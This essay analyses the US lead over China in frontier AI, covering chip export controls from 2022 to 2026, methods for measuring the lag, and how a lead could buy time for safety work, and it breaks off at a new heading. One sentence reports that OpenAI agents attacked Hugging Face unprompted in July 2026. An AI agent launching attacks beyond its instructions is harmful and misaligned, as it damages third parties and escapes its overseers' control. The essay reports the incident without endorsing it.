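# The US lead over China in AI: what one to two years would change compared with one to two months, and whether export controls can secure it

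## What the question is and how US controls came about

Almost all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are in the United States or China, and American companies have usually reached each new level of capability first. The lead is the time between one side reaching a given level and the other side reaching it. The same interval is the second side's lag. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, and some AI developers and policymakers now defend those restrictions as a way to keep the lead long.

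Part of their case concerns safety. A developer far ahead of its rivals can hold back a new model to test it, fix it or secure it better without losing first place. They compare a US lead of 12 to 24 months with a lead of one to two months. If an American company with the longer lead delayed a model by three months, it would still be comfortably ahead. With the shorter lead, a Chinese company would pass it during the delay.

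The figure of one to two years comes from a 2026 policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *2028* argues that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It contrasts this with a "neck-and-neck" race in which Chinese models trail by a few months, so a lead of one to two months would be even smaller than the one in the paper's unfavorable scenario. Most estimates from 2026 put the actual gap at four to nine months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and would gain from restrictions on them.

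The argument combines two questions. The first is how much a lead is worth, which depends on whether companies and governments would really spend the time on safety, and on what else the time would change, for instance in cyberattack and defense. The second is whether the United States can secure such a lead when its main tool is a set of trade rules. These questions need separate answers because a long lead could be valuable even if the United States can't secure one, and the United States could also secure one and waste it.

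### What it takes to train and run a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated over trillions of pieces of text. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out tasks by itself. One chip would need far longer than a human lifetime to do all this, so developers link tens of thousands of specialized chips and run them for weeks or months.

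Running the finished model is a separate expense. The weights now stay fixed, and chips use them to calculate each answer. A single answer takes little computing power, but serving many millions of users takes a great many chips, as does running thousands of copies of a model to do research. Developers also need chips for experiments. Better training methods come from trying many ideas at small scale, so Anthropic argues that a lab with more computing power will also discover more of the methods that save computing power. The computing power used for training, running and experimenting is usually called compute. It also requires electricity. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said in a speech that "keeping those AI systems humming requires large amounts of power" (Boston Global Forum, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024).

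A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the American ones, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), three young companies that do little besides AI, and two internet giants, Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's creator. American developers mostly sell access to their best models and keep the weights on their own servers, while Chinese developers have often published theirs. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, including by removing the safeguards its developer trained into it. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs now seem to be moving away from publishing the weights of their best models.

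### Why chips are easier to control than ideas or people

A government that wants to slow a foreign AI industry could try to withhold the research ideas, skilled people, data or chips that the industry needs. Ideas are the hardest to withhold because they spread through published papers, open-weight models and conversation, and once a Chinese lab understands a training method, nobody can take that knowledge away. A rival can even learn from a model without seeing its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation.

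Controls are difficult to apply to people because the United States wants foreign scientists and engineers to cross its borders. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech that set out the administration's technology strategy, made recruiting them one of four pillars, alongside protecting American technology. The government has shown the same reluctance to restrict people in export law. Under US rules, a company in the United States that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee can be making a "deemed export", but the 2022 license requirement for advanced chips did not cover deemed exports.

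Chips are physical goods with a maker, a buyer and a shipping address. An AI developer needs tens of thousands of them and has to buy again when better ones come out. Very few companies can supply them. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers use, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Huawei designs the leading Chinese alternative, the Ascend series, but Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, so they have trouble making advanced chips well or in quantity.

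Most of this supply chain lies outside the United States, yet American law reaches it. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the 2022 rules, explains that this is possible because all high-end chips, wherever they are made, have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and because China at that time had no homemade substitutes of equal quality. The legal basis for using this connection is the "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US export law to a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US license before it is shipped to China.

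That license comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS lists the goods and destinations that require a license and announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" the applicant has a real chance of approval. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organizations that sellers may not ship listed goods to without a license. Chips are easier to control than ideas, but buyers can still smuggle them or rent the use of them in another country.

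### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, the United States tried to stay a fixed distance ahead. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), it refused exports that had a likely military use or would have made it lose its advantage in an important technology. It otherwise allowed trade. On September 16, 2022, Sullivan announced the end of this approach. He said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He was referring to a lead in chips and didn't specify how many months or years it should be.

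The government was already blocking Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, which had become known on September 1. Critics immediately objected that this would help Chinese chip designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* lays out their argument. Chinese designers had been unable to grow large enough to compete because Nvidia and AMD took their customers, and blocking the American companies would give them that revenue. The objection is still part of the debate, and Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in it.

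On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the first restrictions into a general system. It required licenses for advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It also restricted the help that American citizens and companies may give such factories, the only part of the controls that applied to people. The text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), states that its purpose is to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization (including nuclear weapons), intelligence work and surveillance.

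In October 2023, a year after the first rule, BIS changed the performance test that decides which chips need a license, so that sellers could not design products to fall just under it. It also extended the license requirement to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. The changes were meant to close loopholes in the first rule and make it last, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS also invited comments on the risks of cloud providers that rent out computing power, a gap it did not address by rule until three years later.

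On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls further up the supply chain to 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need for training and for running models at scale. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

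In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. The rule barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, exempted 18 allies and capped sales to roughly 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that it also extended controls to model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted safety and security conditions access to the best models and chips. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced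 that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

**The loosening of 2025 and January 2026.** Trade talks with Beijing led the US to loosen its controls further. On November 10, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a one-year suspension of its "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions on a listed company to any firm it owned by half or more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the suspension as part of the negotiations, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). On January 15, 2026, BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* interprets the change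 as intended to give approved Chinese users wider access to certain American chips.

**November 2026.** Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, an arrangement known as remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Malaysia and its neighbors filled with American hardware. On November 16 BIS released a rule that requires a license for large rentals, to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In the same document it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). BIS described the new rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced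 AI Chips* (2026), reads that as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list time for safety work among its aims for the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024. It announced the first of them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons systems and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who headed the agency, described his task as keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The rule's text mentions AI, but as something China might develop "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

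The December 2024 announcement comes closest to the later argument because it explicitly aimed to slow China's progress in AI, which would lengthen the US lead. In it, BIS also warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both points concern what an adversary might do with AI, not what American developers might do with extra months.

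Some officials may have been thinking about safety even though it is not among the stated reasons. BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and uses them for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so its lawyers would have stated the reasons in those terms either way. But the omission does mean the safety argument was added to a policy already justified on other grounds. Even in Anthropic's paper, the safety argument comes after two others, about the threat of AI-driven repression and the military balance.

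The military aim also explains why the controls affect commercial companies such as DeepSeek. China pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing the barriers between its civilian and defense industries, and BIS argued in 2022 that this makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military use. BIS therefore restricted chip exports to the whole country instead of only to known military buyers, which can also slow commercial AI labs.

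The two aims also require different tests of success. If the controls kept advanced chips out of Chinese weapons programs, they would have achieved much of what BIS intended in 2022, even if DeepSeek's best model were only a week behind OpenAI's. But a one-week lead would be a failure for someone who wants time for safety work.

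## How the lead is measured and how large it is

Measuring the lead requires deciding when two models are equally capable. Researchers give the models the same tests, called benchmarks, and combine each model's results into one score. They then take the best Chinese score and count the months between when an American model first reached it and when a Chinese model did.

### The lag formula

Write C(t) for the best score of any Chinese model released by date t, and U(s) for the best score of any American model released by date s. The lag on date t is then

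lag(t) = t − (the earliest date s on which U(s) ≥ C(t))

Many of these comparisons rely on scores from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

For example, Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, 151.60 points. GPT-5 had not reached that level, and the first American model to do so was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45 points on November 18, 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

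The same calculation gives a lag of eight months for GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on April 7, 2026. It scores 149.94, and GPT-5 was already slightly above that in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 scores less than two points higher than GLM-5.1, yet its lag is three months shorter. The gap is this large because the American frontier rises in steps, one release at a time, and when a Chinese model scores just above one step, its lag is measured from the next.

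Researchers therefore add rules to the basic formula. When comparing the two countries directly, Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal and measures the lag from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. Under this rule, GPT-5 does not count as ahead of GLM-5.1, so GLM-5.1's lag is shorter than eight months. Epoch also averages the lag across every day, because a single day's figure can mislead. The lag grows daily until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly.

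### Looking back and looking ahead

The formula looks backward, from today's best Chinese model to the past date when an American model was equally good. A company deciding whether to hold back a new model needs to know something else, namely how long it will take a Chinese lab to match that model:

wait(t) = (the earliest date s on which C(s) ≥ U(t)) − t

Nobody can calculate how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level until they have reached it. That time equals the lag only if Chinese models keep improving at the American pace. Suppose they are eight points behind and the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which makes the lag about seven months. If Chinese models then improve by only 10 points a year, they will need almost ten months to catch up to today's level, and if they improve by 20 points a year, they will need less than five.

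When a Chinese model has already surpassed a US one, the delay can be measured. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it on Epoch's index came out 14 months later, in May 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it when Epoch published its comparison, which used data up to December 2025. On Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had surpassed o3 by January 27, 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release, with 148.22 points to 147.27.

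The two measures are easy to confuse. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It then predicts that China will match Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic built in 2026, about six months after the original. That may be right, but it assumes that Chinese labs can reproduce an unusually large jump in the usual time.

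The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. It warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag is not a prediction of whether they will repeat those jumps.

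### The main estimates

Epoch's direct comparison runs from 2023 to the end of 2025. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch's other general estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at three months, or seven points. For January to May 2026 it found four months, or eight points. Both lags are shorter than seven months, partly because Epoch uses a generous rule for catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it randomly redraws its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. When Epoch required the open-weight model's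 actual score to be higher, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six.

The gap in points is a useful check because it does not depend on the catching-up rule. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the eight-point gap equals about seven months, and its 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points equals about 6 to 9.5 months. So Epoch's estimates of four months and seven months are much closer than they look.

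The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

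p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's scale also gives a sense of what eight months meant in practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

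Two months later, on June 16, Z.ai released a better Chinese model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capability on par with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and its cyber skills on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

AISI tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated computer networks, including one called "The Last Ones", where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

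Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has the most recent measured figure. On October 16, 2026, Epoch reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on a version of the index built only from cyber tests. A month before, it had found a lag of about seven months on a very different task, following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

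| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
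| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | about 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | 6–7 |

### How the picture moved in the second half of 2026

On July 16, a month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and for a few days the US lead seemed to have gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of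 them and Fable 5 on 12.

A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. When tested on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the strongest American models built an attack that could run any code they chose in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

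The two institutes did not convert these results into a lead in months. The Decoder, a technology news site, said they fit AISI's earlier range of four to seven months, which seems reasonable but is a journalist's reading of the charts.

Around the same time, newspapers quoted the gap as a percentage. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%.

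These percentages compare test scores and can't be converted into months. They tend to shrink on easy tests, because the leader has little room left to improve. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a harder test in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. An average over many easy tests would show a tiny gap even between models eight months apart.

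The estimates stopped falling in the autumn. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months was for the same model. That estimate is near the upper end of the range AISI measured for GLM-5.2 in July, although the difference is small and the two organizations use different tests.

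By late November some observers thought the lead was growing. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and suggests that the gap could now be as long as nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

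Tom's Hardware's nine-month estimate deserves less weight than the measured figures because it relies on a forecast that tighter rules on renting chips and better defenses against distillation will slow Chinese labs down. Tom's Hardware also treats Epoch's cyber result as a gap in general intelligence. Some of the 18-point difference comes from the new version of Artificial Analysis's index, which had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

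Six to seven months is probably the best single estimate of China's lag in late 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same estimate, which is near the middle of the measured range. It is about half the low end of the one-to-two-year lead that Anthropic wants to lock in, and at least three times a lead of one to two months.

Zilan Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win over the past year, even though Chinese models consistently trailed American ones in evaluations. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow American labs to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

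### Where the estimates can go wrong

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests whose questions are public. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with two-month-old models, while CAISI's put it level with an eight-month-old model. The disagreement is largest on tests that DeepSeek could not have practiced on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

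Epoch also says that its index may understate how far open-weight models lag, because they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Private benchmarks are often harder too, so a model that does badly on them may have been trained for the public ones, or it may be weaker at difficult work. In either case, the easier public benchmarks make the gap look too small. DeepSeek and Z.ai sell their models and choose which results to publish. CAISI is part of the US government, but its figure is more credible than theirs because it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

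**Test setup.** A model's score depends on the test harness, which includes the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and how much text it may produce before answering. When CAISI left out a set of instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10%. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that the models would not refuse cyber tasks. This is the right way to measure what they can do, but ordinary customers can't use the models in that form.

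**Unreleased models.** All of these estimates use the date when a developer releases a model or lets outsiders test it, which may be months after the model was finished. If an American company finishes a model in January but tests it until April before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in July, the measured lead is three months but the real lead is six. If American companies began using their lead to delay releases for safety work, the measured lead would shrink even if the real lead stayed the same.

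Epoch says its figures may also be too low because leading closed labs don't always release their best models. But if Chinese labs keep more of their best work private, outsiders will judge them by older models and overestimate the American lead. Anthropic says Chinese labs are starting to do this, and Axios reported in August that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

Several of the figures are about open-weight models, but people quote them as figures about China. Although open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, the open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and excludes closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. An American open-weight model that is ahead of the Chinese ones shortens the open-weight lag without bringing any Chinese lab closer to the frontier.

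**Differences between fields.** The lag varies between and within fields, which a single number hides. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by two months less in cyber than overall. Within cyber, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a five-month-old frontier model on short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the long network attack. Sonnet 4.5 is seven months older than V4 Pro and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. Chinese models tend to fall further behind on tasks that require carrying out a plan over many steps. AISI cautions that it has fewer of these long tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan.

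Most of these biases, particularly those from public tests and unreleased American models, make the lead look smaller than it is. That is a reason to lean toward the upper half of the four-to-nine-month range, but it doesn't justify an estimate close to two years.

### What a month is worth

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, has put the US lead at "six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours. How much a month counts depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Rounding Epoch's 14 points a year up to 15 makes each month worth 1.25 points. A two-month lead is then 2.5 points, a 12-month lead 15 points, and a 24-month lead 30 points.

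With a one-year lead, American companies would have GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, while the best Chinese model would be comparable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Those two models are about 16 points apart. A two-year lead would be roughly the 29-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026).

A two-month lead would be hard to detect. It would amount to about 2.5 points, and Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 is more than four times as wide, running from 148 to 159. If the true lead fell to one or two months, the two sides could disagree about who was ahead and both find support in the scores.

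Another way to express the difference is by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every d months, then a lead of m months multiplies it by 2^(m/d). With a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates, the results are:

| Lead in months | ECI points, at 15 a year | Time horizon, doubling every 4 months |
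|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.4 times as long |
| 4 | 5 | 2 times |
| 9 | 11 | 5 times |
| 12 | 15 | 8 times |
| 24 | 30 | 64 times |

Suppose the best Chinese model can handle tasks that take a person an eight-hour working day. An American model two months ahead could handle tasks of about 11 hours, and one 12 months ahead could handle tasks of 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work. A model 24 months ahead could handle tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of work, so it could take on whole projects.

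The calculation assumes that progress continues at its present speed, and the results are sensitive to that assumption. If horizons doubled every seven months, a 24-month lead would multiply them by 11 instead of 64. The calculation also assumes that one trend describes all kinds of work, although the lag varies from field to field. Neither scale measures danger directly. A difference of a few points could matter a great deal if it were enough for a model to break into well-defended networks without help, for example.

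A lag measured in months can also shrink because the frontier is advancing faster. According to Epoch AI, the frontier began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. A gap of eight points would have taken about 12 months to cross at the earlier pace and takes a little over six at the present one. If a Chinese developer had stayed eight points behind throughout, its lag would therefore have fallen by nearly half without its score getting any closer to the frontier.

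## How a lead becomes time for safety work

A leader can use some of its lead for safety work by delaying development, but it will be overtaken if it delays for longer than its lead. The case for a long lead also rests on two claims. The first is that the leader has to stay in front, because otherwise the strongest model would belong to a developer that is less careful or answers to a hostile government. The second is that some important safety work takes longer than two months. If both are true, a lead of one to two months is too short for that work, but one to two years could be enough.

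### From Aschenbrenner to Anthropic

The contrast between years and months goes back at least to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. One section is titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned set of notes on the essay, describes that lead as "years, not months", which would provide a margin for both safety and stability.

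Aschenbrenner also believed the United States would soon lose its lead. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months it would "leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He later founded a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial stake in how the competition turns out.

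In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated how much of a US lead could go to safety work. He had just published an essay arguing that R1 made export controls more important. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing would stop them. But if the United States were two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe. That would use a quarter of the lead. He called this his best guess and added that it might be futile.

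In the same interview, Amodei distinguished two ways of staying ahead. A country can speed up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or it can hold its rival back. Both can lengthen the lead, but only holding the rival back gives society more time to prepare. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies in July 2028. If the Americans speed up, reach it in July 2027 and then wait six months, they move past the dangerous level in January 2028, as they would have done anyway. They have had six months to study the dangerous model, but the rest of society has had no extra time to prepare. If export controls instead delay the Chinese companies until January 2029, the Americans can wait until July 2028 and still be six months ahead.

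Anthropic's May 2026 paper focuses more on the pressure of a close race than on using a lead to delay models. Anthropic argues that in such a race, companies in both countries would feel pushed to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the paper's favorable scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this interval "breathing room" and wants democracies to use it to set rules and norms for AI. Anthropic does not say there that companies should use the time to hold models back.

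Amodei took that step in September. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had changed his mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He now wanted companies to slow down, but he wrote, in a sentence Qian quotes, that "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have. If they slowed down by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

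*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if it widens the lead by holding China back, as in the example with the dates. Both requests also suit Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Export controls hinder its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown that also applied to its American competitors would put it at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

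### How much delay a lead allows

A leader that used up its whole lead would be level with its rival at the end, and would be behind if it had overestimated the lead. It also has to allow for what the rival learns from it in the meantime. So

usable delay = lead − margin for measurement error − leakage during the delay

All three quantities are in months. Leakage is the progress the follower makes during the delay, beyond its normal pace, by using the leader's work.

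Two months is a reasonable margin for error, because tests of the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2, gave lags from four to almost seven months in July 2026. Nobody has measured leakage in this sense, so this illustration assumes that the follower gains one extra month for every four months of delay. The last column of the table applies Amodei's 2025 ratio, a quarter of the lead.

| Lead in months | Margin for error | Leakage | Usable delay | A quarter of the lead |
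|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 4.5 |

If the US keeps two months of its lead as a margin for error, an 18-month lead allows 16 months of delay, a six-month lead allows four, and a two-month lead allows none. Tripling the lead from six months to 18 therefore quadruples the delay it allows.

A leader with four usable months could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight, and either way it would reach the next level of capability four months later than it otherwise would have. Amodei hopes that slowing down would add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. On the table's assumptions, one extra year requires a lead of 17 months and two extra years require a lead of 32. The best estimate of the present lead is six to seven months, so the United States can't yet gain even one extra year by slowing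 down alone. For that it would need a lead in the middle of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range, or an agreement under which China slowed down too. Amodei proposes coordination with China as the last of three steps.

Leakage is the least certain term. In the extreme case, China steals the weights of the leader's best model and the whole lead disappears at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) therefore calls the US lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can take it by theft or distillation. Parrack, who works at the research organization Forethought, favors slowing down partly because it would give American labs time to secure themselves.

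At the other extreme, leakage could be negative. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models once they are released. In its article on what a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would miss six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. If this halved the speed of Chinese progress, a six-month lead with the same two-month margin would allow a usable delay of eight months instead of about three.

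That effect would probably take a while to appear, because Chinese labs could still work with all the earlier American models. It also depends on companies keeping the new models truly private. Still, it means the table may be too pessimistic about delays in release, as opposed to delays in development.

A two-month margin is too small for an 18-month lead, however, because estimating a long lead partly means forecasting how fast the follower will improve. If Chinese labs began to gain 20 points a year on Epoch's index instead of 14, they would reach the leader's present level in less than 13 months rather than 18.

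### How long safety work takes

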